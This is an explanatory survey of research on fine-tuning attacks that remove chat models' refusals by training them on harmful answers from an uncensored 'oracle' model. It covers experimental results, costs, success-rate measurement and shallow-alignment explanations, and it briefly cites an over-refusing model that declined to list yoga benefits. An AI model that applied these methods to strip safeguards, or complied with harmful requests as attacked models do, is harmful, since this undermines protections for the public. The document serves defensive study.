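# Fine-tuning data from uncensored models: how a model can inherit another's willingness to comply with harmful requests

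## What the attack consists of

Developers train chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to refuse requests for help with crime, violence and other harm. Further training, or fine-tuning, can undo this. In one form of the attack, an attacker collects answers to harmful requests from a model that does not refuse them, then fine-tunes a model trained to refuse on those answers until it complies too. Two research groups demonstrated the method in late 2023. One attacked models that anyone can download (Yang, Wang and colleagues, *Shadow Alignment*, 2023), and the other attacked GPT-4 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, 2023).

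### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its replies one token at a time. Developers build a chat model in stages. The first is pretraining, in which the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). During pretraining, the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output, also called weights) gradually encode a broad range of information. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but follows instructions poorly. Developers then train it on example requests paired with good answers, a stage called instruction tuning.

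Safety training uses the same kind of material, but the developer pairs harmful requests with refusals. Most developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs that people prefer and penalises the others. This training teaches the model to refuse, and older models do so in formulaic wording. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to a chat version of Meta's Llama 2, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

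*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes how GPT-5's training replaced the choice between complying and refusing with three kinds of response: a full answer, an answer kept to a safe level of generality, and a refusal that offers a reason and alternatives. If a newer model trained this way lost much of its safety training, the main sign could be answers with too much detail. The 2023 attacks used older models trained to either comply or refuse, so it was fairly natural to ask whether they had stopped refusing.

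### The oracle, the target and the attacker

The attack uses two models, an oracle that answers harmful requests and a target that has been safety-trained. The attacker sends requests to the oracle, then fine-tunes the target on those requests paired with the oracle's answers. The attacker needs only the oracle's text, and the two models can differ in size, design and developer.

The word "oracle" comes from *Shadow Alignment*, where Yang and colleagues call the answering model an "oracle LM". It does not imply that the answers are correct. (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use the word differently in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, where the "oracle" is the ideal verdict on whether a response counts as harmful, which a practical judge can only approximate.) Yang and colleagues took answers from a model instead of writing them by hand because human writing is expensive.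 Text from a language model is also more predictable than human prose, so they expected a target model to learn it with less damage to its other abilities.

That second reason matters because a broken model is of little use to an attacker. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), a study of defences, counts an attack as successful only if the target complies with harmful requests and keeps its general capability, which rules out a target that produces harmful but incoherent text.

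The attack is a kind of distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Ordinary distillation uses a strong teacher to improve the student's skills. In this attack the teacher can be the weaker model, because the attacker wants the student to learn its willingness to comply with harmful requests. The attack also differs from model extraction, which aims to copy a model's capabilities or parameters without its owner's permission.

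### The imitation loss

Fine-tuning of this sort adjusts the target so that the oracle's answers become more probable, word by word. For one request and one answer, the quantity that training reduces is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is the oracle's answer, and $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens. The token at position $t$ is $y_t$, and $y_{<t}$ is all the answer tokens before it. The target's parameters, $\theta$, start at their values after safety training. The term $p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the target assigns to the oracle's next token, given the request and the answer so far. The sum runs over the answer only, so the target does not learn to write requests. Training lowers the average of $L$ over all the collected pairs.

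The logarithm of a probability near 1 is close to zero, and the logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number. The loss puts a minus sign in front of the logarithm, so it is high wherever the target assigns a low probability to the oracle's wording. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target assigns a probability of 0.001 to "Certainly" as the first word of its reply to some request. That token adds about 6.9 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the token adds about 0.1. The probabilities at each position sum to one, so raising the probability of "Certainly" lowers the combined probability of all other openings, including "I cannot".

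The loss trains the model to reproduce $y$, regardless of whether $y$ is harmful, true or permitted. The supervised part of safety training uses the same loss with refusals as $y$, which teaches the model to refuse. When $y$ is instead a compliant answer from the oracle, the model learns to comply, and it also learns the tone, length and mistakes of the oracle's answers.

The formula also guarantees only a closer fit to the answers in the dataset. It does not guarantee that the target will comply with requests the dataset never covered, though in experiments the target often does.

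### Willingness and capability

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that a model gives useful help with a forbidden request only when it is both willing and capable. Its willingness and capability can come from different sources.

Suppose a large model knows a lot about gardening, but its developer has trained it to decline every gardening question. A small model answers all such questions, often badly. Someone collects the small model's answers about lawns and tomatoes and fine-tunes the large model on them. A user then asks the large model how to prune a wisteria. The collected answers don't mention wisteria, and the small model couldn't give sensible advice about it. If the training has worked, the large model has picked up the small model's willingness to answer and uses its own knowledge from pretraining to do so.

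This fits evidence cited in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. It also fits the GPT-4 experiment, where the oracle was a much weaker model, yet the fine-tuned GPT-4 stayed within about three percentage points of the original on five standard benchmarks. Those benchmarks cover subjects such as school mathematics and common sense, so the results show that the target kept its general abilities, but are only indirect evidence that its harmful answers drew on them.

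The gardening example is also simpler than a real attack. Fine-tuning trains the target to reproduce the small model's errors about tomatoes as well as its willingness to discuss them, so an inaccurate small model can make the target worse on the topics the dataset covers. Making the target willing to answer also achieves little if it lacks the relevant knowledge.

### Who can inspect the data

An attacker can fine-tune a target model in two settings. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) includes both in its threat model. In the first, the target is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and the attacker trains it on private hardware, choosing the data and every detail of the procedure. In the second, the company that made the model keeps the parameters. The attacker, as a customer, uploads a dataset, the company trains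 the model on it, and the attacker gets access to the modified model but not a copy of it.

| | Downloadable weights | Company's fine-tuning service |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the training | The attacker | The company |
| Who can inspect the training data | The attacker alone | The attacker and the company |
| Who can test the result before use | The attacker alone | The company, before it grants access |
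| Who can monitor later use | Nobody, if the attacker runs the model privately | The company, which hosts the model |
| Can the developer withdraw the model | No; copies persist | Yes |

A defender's options depend on whether the attacker fine-tunes open weights or uses a company's fine-tuning service. With open weights, the developer's last chance to protect the model is before release. Casper and colleagues note that users can trivially switch off external filters and that nobody can centrally monitor such models. *Antibody* (2026) describes a fine-tuning service where the attacker acts through the uploaded dataset and the company fully controls the training. In the scenario of *Surgery* (2026), the provider may also be legally liable for a harmful custom model it hosts.

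A provider may be able to inspect a dataset without recognising what is wrong with it. *Surgery* assumes that harmful and benign examples are mixed together and that the provider cannot separate them. This is deliberately pessimistic, which suits tests of defences that work during training.

If a company hosts the oracle, it can see the harmful requests as they come in. If the attacker runs the oracle privately, no outsider sees the requests or the answers.

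### Where an attacker finds an oracle

Some oracles are older models, such as the early OpenAI model that Yang and colleagues picked for its strong ability to answer sensitive questions. Base models with no safety training behave similarly, though less consistently than one might expect. On the 330 harmful instructions mentioned above, the base version of Llama 2 produced harmful output in 68.6% of cases and the base version of Google's Gemma in 85.4%.

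Modified open-weight models are a larger source. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Souly and colleagues included one such model in their study because it often gave high-quality answers to forbidden requests, and they needed genuinely harmful answers to test their scoring method. A model produced by one attack can also generate the answers for another dataset. For their 2024 paper, Qi and colleagues generated harmful answers with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo from earlier research that had removed its safeguards by fine-tuning.

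Developers' own versions without refusals are the least documented kind of uncensored model. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned them adversarially to learn how dangerous a modified copy could become, and stated that these versions did not reach its high capability thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which mentions the exercise, also records no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. An internal version would be a more dangerous oracle than an old or weak model, because its answers could give the target knowledge it lacks as well as a willingness to comply. There is no public evidence that an attacker has used one.

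### How researchers measure success

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers; the refusal rate is the share it refuses. Both depend on how a person or program judges what counts as an answer, and studies of this attack have used different criteria.

These papers measure success differently, so their success rates are not directly comparable. Yang and colleagues used rules to filter out refusals, then checked the remaining responses by hand because some replies objected at first but then answered. Two annotators also separately graded harm from 1 to 5. Zhan and colleagues sorted responses into fully harmful, partially harmful and not harmful, and counted the first two classes as successes, so an answer that came with a warning still counted. In the 2023 study, Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 grade each response from 1 to 5 and reported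 the share that received the top grade.

The results also depend on which requests are used for testing. The unmodified GPT-4 answered four of the 59 requests in Zhan and colleagues' test set. One of the four asked for tax advice, and the researchers thought it was unclear whether the other three broke OpenAI's rules.

The crudest judge is a program that searches for stock refusal phrases and counts a success when it finds none. A response can pass that test and still be worthless. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates requests into less common languages. They measured a success rate of 96.0% with phrase matching and 2.7% with a language model that graded the content. They also read 50 of the final responses from one target model and found that 31 were the request translated back into English. They did not check their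 model judge against human labels, so 2.7% may not be the true figure, but the echoed requests are plainly failures.

Souly and colleagues did compare judges with people, on 1,361 responses that five human labellers had graded. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overstated harm by 0.484 on average. Their own method overstated it by 0.012. It scores each response as

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

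where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two grades run from 0 to 1 after rescaling. The first factor captures willingness and the second capability. An answer that is neither specific nor convincing at all scores zero, exactly as a refusal does.

Success rates also depend on the number of attempts, because many studies count a request as answered if any one of several tries succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if each independent try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 90 tries is about 60%. They also gave an unmodified Llama 2 chat model 50 harmful requests, 100 times each, without any attack. The success rate was 100% according to phrase matching and 50% according to the model judge. A fine-tuned target that complies on the first try has changed a great deal from that baseline, but a study that gave the fine-tuned model more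 tries than the original would exaggerate the change. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that success rates for prompting attacks are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and the judge measures it accurately. Their formal treatment leaves out fine-tuning attacks, but the same conditions apply when a study compares a target before and after training.

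## Experiments that train on an unaligned model's harmful answers

The two founding studies, published in October and November 2023, tested how often the fine-tuned models answered new harmful requests and whether they could still do ordinary tasks. The main experiment in each study used at most a few hundred of the unaligned model's answers.

### One hundred answers and eight chat models

Yang and colleagues built their dataset around 13 scenarios that OpenAI's usage policy restricted at the time, such as fraud, hate speech and malware. GPT-4 wrote the questions and the oracle answered them. The dataset contained more than 23,000 question-answer pairs, but the main experiment used only 100, all single-turn and in English.

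The researchers targeted eight chat models from five organisations, each with 7 or 13 billion parameters. They kept three scenarios (illegal activity, hate speech and malware) out of the training data and drew 200 test questions from them. They reported the attack success rate, which they call the violation rate, averaged over three sets of responses. The table also gives each model's average score on six standard benchmarks covering factual knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, multilingual questions, reading comprehension and common sense.

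| Target | Violation rate before | Violation rate after | Benchmark average before | Benchmark average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (Meta) | 0.0% | 98.5% | 47.2 | 47.3 |
| Llama 2 13B (Meta) | 0.0% | 99.5% | 55.8 | 55.1 |
| Falcon 7B (Technology Innovation Institute) | 25.5% | 99.0% | 35.0 | 35.6 |
| InternLM 7B (Shanghai AI Laboratory) | 14.0% | 99.0% | 46.2 | 48.8 |
| Baichuan 2 7B (Baichuan) | 18.0% | 98.0% | 49.1 | 48.4 |
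| Baichuan 2 13B (Baichuan) | 19.0% | 99.5% | 57.1 | 57.5 |
| Vicuna 7B (Large Model Systems Organization) | 18.0% | 99.5% | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| Vicuna 13B (Large Model Systems Organization) | 8.0% | 98.5% | 55.1 | 55.0 |

Before the attack, Falcon answered a quarter of the harmful questions and the two Llama models answered none. Afterwards, all eight models answered at least 98%. Meta had trained its Llama models on about 100,000 safety examples, a thousand times the size of the attack dataset. Training on even 50 pairs raised the violation rate of Llama 2 13B to 93.0%, and 500 raised it to 100%. A small number of examples is probably enough because refusal depends heavily on the first few words of a reply.

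Two annotators also graded responses to the test questions, rating 76% of them extremely harmful and another 18% very harmful. Responses that agree to help but provide no content, which inflate scores from phrase matching, therefore cannot explain the high rates. The annotators graded harm rather than accuracy, so some of the harmful answers may have been wrong.

The three test scenarios never appeared in training, so the result shows that the targets' new willingness to comply spread beyond the topics in the dataset. It is harder to judge how far it spread. The ten training scenarios included fraud, physical harm and privacy violations, and questions about these can closely resemble questions about illegal activity. GPT-4 also wrote both the training and the test questions, so they probably shared a style. But some of the training scenarios were mild, covering legal, financial and health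 advice, with sample questions about evicting a tenant or treating chronic pain.

Yang and colleagues also varied the number of scenarios in the training data while keeping the total at 100 pairs. Going from two scenarios to ten raised an automated harm score from 0.0138 to 0.0153. The difference is small and they gave no margin of error, so the number of scenarios may have hardly mattered.

The attack also worked in languages it hadn't used. The researchers machine-translated the 200 test questions and gave them to two of the target models, both attacked with English data only. Llama 2 13B's violation rate rose from 19.5% to 98.5% in Chinese and from 19.0% to 92.5% in French. Baichuan 2 13B's rose from 7.0% to 88.0% in Chinese and from 17.5% to 97.0% in French. The original Llama model had refused every English question but answered nearly a fifth of the translated ones, so its safety training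 had carried over to other languages less completely than the attack later did.

In a smaller test, two annotators held 30 conversations with attacked models, each starting with a held-out question that the model answered harmfully. The model's second reply was also harmful in 28 of them, and the rate fell slightly over the third and fourth turns. The training data contained no follow-up questions, so Yang and colleagues suggest that the models were using conversational ability they already had.

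Average benchmark scores on ordinary tasks changed by between −1.0 and +2.6 points, but individual scores changed more. Baichuan 2 7B lost 6.3 points on a test of everyday physical reasoning and gained 7.9 on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Yang and colleagues think safety training may have suppressed some abilities that the attack then restored, although the changes could also be noise, since they went in both directions. Scores on TruthfulQA, which the researchers used as one measure of helpfulness, fell as the number of attack examples grew.

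### A weaker oracle for GPT-4

Zhan and colleagues had far less control over the model they fine-tuned, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service let them choose little besides the training examples. They generated the harmful answers with an uncensored version of Meta's Llama 2 70B.

Three undergraduate assistants wrote 78 requests that broke OpenAI's terms of service, and the researchers added 520 from an existing benchmark. They randomly set aside 59 of these requests for testing. The unaligned model answered the rest, and one author read the answers and discarded the harmless ones, which left 340 request-answer pairs for training. The original GPT-4 gave harmful answers to four of the 59 test requests (6.8%), compared with 56 (94.9%) for the fine-tuned version.

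A test with 59 requests leaves some uncertainty. The simplest formula for a 95% confidence interval is unsuitable here, because for 56 out of 59 its upper limit comes out above 100%. The Wilson interval avoids this:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed share, $n$ is the number of requests, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $\hat p = 56/59$ and $n = 59$, the interval runs from about 86% to 98%. For the original model's four out of 59, it runs from about 3% to 16%. This gap is too wide to be explained by chance in the choice of requests. But the target could still refuse as many as one request in eight, or almost none.

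The interval also does not account for other sources of error. One author generated the responses and another labelled them, in a procedure the paper describes as single-blind, and the labels depend on a single labeller's judgement. The interval does not measure how much the result would vary if the researchers repeated the fine-tuning.

In a follow-up, Zhan and colleagues found that about 30 pairs were enough to bring the rate close to 100%, although more of the answers came with warnings or discouragement. They put the cost of the full attack at under $245: $135 for writing the requests, about $45 for generating and sorting the oracle's answers, and $63 for fine-tuning GPT-4. They estimated the fine-tuning cost by scaling up the price for GPT-3.5.

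### What the weaker oracle shows

If GPT-4 had picked up the oracle's level of ability along with its willingness, its benchmark scores should have dropped toward the oracle's. After fine-tuning, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, fell only from 0.820 to 0.813. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reports a score of 0.62 on the same exam for the ordinary chat version of Llama 2 70B. The two teams may have run the exam differently, but the fine-tuned GPT-4 remained much closer to the original GPT-4 than to a model of the oracle's class.

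Among the five benchmarks, the score fell most on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, from 0.851 to 0.821. The school mathematics scores, 0.37 before fine-tuning and 0.35 after, are weak evidence of whether fine-tuning damaged mathematical ability, because the way Zhan and colleagues ran the test probably hid most of what both OpenAI models could do. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 0.02 in their test, while Yang and colleagues recorded 0.261 for the much smaller Llama 2 7B on the same benchmark.

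The training data probably affected mainly GPT-4's willingness to comply with harmful requests. The whole set was about 88,000 tokens, which is too little to teach a large model much about the world.

There is less direct evidence about the quality of the harmful answers. In one case study, the fine-tuned GPT-4 gave detailed instructions for a task that Zhan and colleagues say open-source models struggle with. This suggests the knowledge came from GPT-4, but it is a single example, and the researchers report no independent check that the instructions would work.

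Zhan and colleagues also wrote 16 requests that were more complex and potentially more dangerous than the training data. The fine-tuned model answered ten and refused six. The interval for ten out of 16 is wide, about 39% to 82%, but lies entirely below the interval for the 59 ordinary test requests. After further prompting, the fine-tuned model eventually gave harmful answers to the other six as well, while the original GPT-4 kept refusing.

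These refusals seem to conflict with the results of Yang and colleagues, whose target models answered nearly everything in three untrained categories. The requests may explain the difference, since Yang and colleagues tested short questions from the same source as the training questions, while Zhan and colleagues chose 16 requests for their difficulty. GPT-4 may also have had more thorough safety training than the open-weight models. Neither study tested these explanations, so a success rate above 90% on familiar kinds of request is weak evidence that a model will answer the requests that worry developers most.

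### What the designs cannot separate

Each study used only one oracle, so the two papers cannot show whether the choice of oracle matters. Zhan and colleagues list the lack of a comparison between oracles among their limitations. A better test would fine-tune the same target several times on the same requests, with answers from a strong oracle, a weak one and human writers. Yang and colleagues expected a model's answers to damage the target less than human writing would, but they did not test this by training a target on human-written answers.

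Yang and colleagues also checked their 100 main pairs by hand and lightly corrected the grammar. In the GPT-4 study, an author who knew what the data was for removed harmless answers. An attacker who used an oracle's raw output might get a weaker effect or need more examples. OpenAI added filtering after Zhan and colleagues disclosed the attack, so the 2023 cost and success rate may no longer apply.

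### Whether the attack needs an oracle

In 2023, Qi and colleagues tested three kinds of fine-tuning data. The first was a set of harmful examples from a dataset that Anthropic had collected in earlier red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make models misbehave. They describe that red-teaming as a search for inputs that elicit harmful output from models, so models probably wrote the answers. The second was a set of ten examples that they wrote themselves, which contained no harmful content but trained the target model to put obedience first. The third was ordinary instruction datasets, including Alpaca and Dolly, that people use to make models more helpful.

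The table gives the share of 330 harmful instructions, spread over 11 categories, for which a target's response received the top harm grade.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2 7B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 hand-written examples, no harmful content | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
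| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions, which the researchers kept the same before and after training. The figures for the hand-written examples are the highest of several runs, and the lowest for GPT-3.5 Turbo was 7.3%. The test requests in that experiment also followed the format of the training examples, which may have raised the rates.

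Ten examples designed to produce obedience, none of which contained a harmful answer, could weaken GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals about as much as ten harmful ones. An attacker therefore does not need an unaligned model's answers to make another model comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, ordinary datasets with no hostile purpose, also weakened refusals in both models, but much less than the harmful answers or the obedience examples did.

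Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 chat models of three sizes, up to 70 billion parameters, and the instruction-following version of Mixtral. They trained on synthetic (model-generated) instructions and answers, but did not name the model that generated them and withheld the dataset to prevent misuse. Their method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. This reduces the memory needed for training, so the attack needed only one graphics processor and cost less than $200.

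On a benchmark of 783 questions in seven categories of misuse, the original 70B model refused 744 and the modified one refused five. The researchers counted refusals by phrase matching, then had a human annotator read the modified model's responses and added any refusals the matching had missed. The modified model scored 0.01 higher than the original on both MMLU and HellaSwag, a common-sense test.

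The benchmark had an eighth category, copyright, which the training data did not cover. Including its 103 questions raised the refusal rate from 0.6% to 1.9%. This implies about 12 refusals on copyright, or roughly one question in nine, compared with five across the other seven categories. As in the GPT-4 study, refusals were more common on requests unlike the training data, although most refusals had disappeared on those requests too. The refusal rate does not measure how useful the harmful answers were.

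Later methods remove refusals without training on harmful answers. *Fool's Gold* (2026) includes in its survey of earlier work a reinforcement learning method that does this using one request and no answer to copy. Directional ablation involves no fine-tuning and suppresses a pattern of activity inside the model that refusal depends on. In newer models, refusal seems to depend on several such patterns, so the technique has needed refinement.

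These alternatives make oracles less important for open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can remove refusals in several ways. A customer of a fine-tuning service has fewer options. If the service accepts only example conversations, an attacker has to find or write the replies, and an oracle can easily produce as many as needed.

### Tests on later models

Work since 2023 covers newer models, though little of it repeats the original design. Kumar (2024), in *Overriding Safety Protections of Open-Source Models*, comes fairly close, training Llama 3.1 8B on a ready-made collection of unsafe answers. A sample answer refers to its author as an AI, so a model probably wrote at least some of them. After training, the attack success rate on 320 test requests was 94%. Kumar gives the rate before training as 59%, but the paper's own counts (131 unsafe responses and 189 safe ones) give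 41%, so the rise was either 35 or 53 percentage points.

The dataset contained both a safe and an unsafe reply to every request, and Kumar trained a second copy of the model on the safe replies as a control. All three versions then answered 1,000 trivia questions twice, the second time with a false statement before each question.

| Model | Accuracy, question alone | Accuracy after a false statement |
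|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.1% | 49.2% |
| Trained on unsafe answers | 52.1% | 29.1% |
| Trained on safe answers | 55.5% | 44.4% |

The model trained on unsafe answers became much easier to mislead. Fine-tuning alone cannot fully explain this, because the version trained on safe replies was affected far less. Perhaps a model trained to go along with any request also goes along with a false premise, but Kumar did not test this. The result qualifies the claim that attacked models keep their abilities. A standard benchmark, which presents each question without interference, would have shown a loss of only three points.

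The attack has also become faster and cheaper. *Badllama 3* (2024) estimates that removing safety training took hundreds of hours of processor time in 2022, tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. In the paper's experiments, standard fine-tuning methods removed it from Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

Such results depend on how well the attacker tunes the procedure, and a badly tuned attack can make a model look safer than it is. *TamperBench* (2026) therefore runs 40 trials of each attack to search for effective settings. It covers 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters and includes further tests on models of 32 and 70 billion. It grades responses with the scoring method of Souly and colleagues. It reports the worst result across all attacks, since an attacker needs only one that works, and also the average across malicious ones.

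The best-resourced test was OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). The researchers removed the model's refusals with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, rather than by training it to copy an oracle's answers. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its performance on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing time, far more than a $245 budget would buy.

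Wallace and colleagues then trained the model further in biology and cybersecurity. On one long-form biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After training, it scored above the human expert baseline. They attribute the gains in biology partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to better skills, but the final score doesn't show how much each contributed. On troubleshooting laboratory protocols, a task less likely to trigger refusals in the released model, the fine-tuned version still scored below the experts.

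In biology, the fine-tuned model beat OpenAI's o3 on only one of the internal tests, by one point. For cybersecurity, the researchers briefly tried supervised fine-tuning, the general type of training that imitation attacks use, and found it minimally effective. This is consistent with the view that copying answers changes willingness more easily than it changes skill, but the researchers did not describe the data in enough detail to confirm it.

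OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of the biology evaluations, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. The comparison included Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other models, and they acknowledge that the comparison underestimates what malicious versions of those models could do. It therefore doesn't measure how easily an attacker could remove a Kimi model's refusals.

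Independent work on Kimi K3, a later model in the series, has focused on cyber capability. NIST, the US standards agency, published preliminary results from its own AI centre and the UK AI Security Institute, including a test of whether models could turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. In a separate simulation of a network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The leading US models averaged 28.5 steps, and GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in this area, averaged 11. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The tests show what an attacker could gain by removing the model's refusals, but they don't measure how hard the refusals would be to remove.

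The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot test of how AI models respond to terrorist misuse. The test found almost no guardrails on open-weight models modified by directional ablation, which removes refusals by editing a model's internals. This supports the general point that open-weight safeguards are removable, but it adds no evidence about training on an oracle's answers.

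## Why a few copied answers change a model's willingness

The attack by Yang and colleagues used about a thousandth as many examples as Meta had used to make Llama 2 safe. This difference suggests that safety training changes only a small part of what a model does, or a part that is easy to change back. Some researchers have looked for that part in the probabilities a model gives to each word and others in its internal activity, while a few have studied the training data instead.

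### The opening words of a reply

The probability that a model produces a given answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If $h$ is a harmful answer to the request $x$, and $h_1$ is its first token, then

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x) \times p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

where $h_{>1}$ is everything after the first token. Safety training can make the whole answer improbable by lowering the first factor alone. The second factor can stay close to 1, in which case the model would almost certainly finish the harmful answer if it ever began one. In their 2024 paper, Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment and argue that the chat models of the time had it.

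When base models were forced to open each reply with a stock refusal phrase, the rate of harmful output fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama 2, depending on the phrase, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. The base models had learned in pretraining that text that opens with a refusal seldom goes on to comply. Safety training can therefore reduce harmful output just by making such openings likely.

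To see whether real chat models use the shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each one with its base version at every position in a set of harmful answers. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to $v$ as the next token. The divergence is zero where the two models' probabilities are the same. In both the Llama and the Gemma pair, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Consistent with this, the chat version of Llama 2 continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases when its reply already contained the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when it contained the first 40.

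Ordinary training methods give a model little reason to learn to refuse after the opening of a reply. Human-written example refusals do not start by complying and then back out. In reinforcement learning, the model's score depends on replies it generates itself, and once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces the harmful continuation that would earn a penalty.

The imitation loss then makes the opening easy to reverse. If a safety-trained model gives a compliant opening word a probability of 0.01, the loss on that word is $-\ln 0.01$, or about 4.6. A later word in the same answer with a probability of 0.8 has a loss of only 0.22. Training follows the slope of the loss, which is $p - 1$ with respect to the model's raw score for the correct word. The slope is −0.99 for the opening word and −0.20 for the later one, so training pushes about five times as hard on the opening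 word.

Compliant openings resemble one another, so a hundred examples all push the model in much the same direction. An answer has many more later words than opening ones, and 150 words at a probability of 0.8 each would add about 33 to the loss, but these words differ from answer to answer, so their effects probably largely cancel. They also have high probabilities because the model could already predict them, so learning to reproduce them requires little change to what it knows.

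When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful question-answer pairs, the loss and the size of the gradient (which determines how much training adjusts the parameters) were largest at the first few tokens of the answers. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% at the start to 22.4% after two parameter updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

They also tested this more directly by altering the loss so that it resisted changes to the first five tokens and barely constrained the later ones. Fine-tuning on the same kind of harmful data then produced an attack success rate of 4.6% in Llama 2, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. In Gemma the rates were 1.9% and 81.6%. This is fairly strong evidence that, in these two models, most of the damage comes from changes to the first few tokens of a response.

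Qi and colleagues tested whether deepening the safety training would stop the attack, with mixed results. They trained Llama 2 further on 256 examples in which a reply begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The share of harmful continuations after five harmful tokens fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, so the safety training now reached further into the reply. Shallow safety training makes the attack quicker, but the deepened model was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data, although the success rate was lower in several cases.

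"Shallow" is also a matter of degree. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers. A standard method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers still suppressed tokens between positions 20 and 100, but only weakly, averaging 3.3 compared with 9.0 for a staged version of the same training.

The best evidence against an explanation based on opening words alone comes from Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), whose paper *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* introduces a defence called SafeHold. They fine-tuned a coding model from Alibaba's Qwen family on harmful programming examples, gave it 110 harmful requests, and grouped the requests by how likely the model was to open its reply with a refusal.

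| Probability of a refusal opening | Requests | Replies that opened with a refusal, then turned harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 68 | 52 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 32 | 22 |

Of the 110 replies, 83 began by refusing and then complied. A refusal phrase had been enough to keep even an untrained base model mostly safe, so fine-tuning must have changed how this model continues a refusal as well as how it starts a reply. The result covers one model and one training set, but Yang and colleagues had seen the same pattern in some replies in 2023.

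### A refusal signal shared across topics

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Each list defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in that space is a pattern in which some numbers rise and others fall together. Many researchers think that models represent concepts as such directions.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a single direction in the activations that largely controlled refusal. Suppressing activity along this direction made the models answer most harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, a version of Gemma refused to list three health benefits of yoga, saying the information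 could be dangerous.

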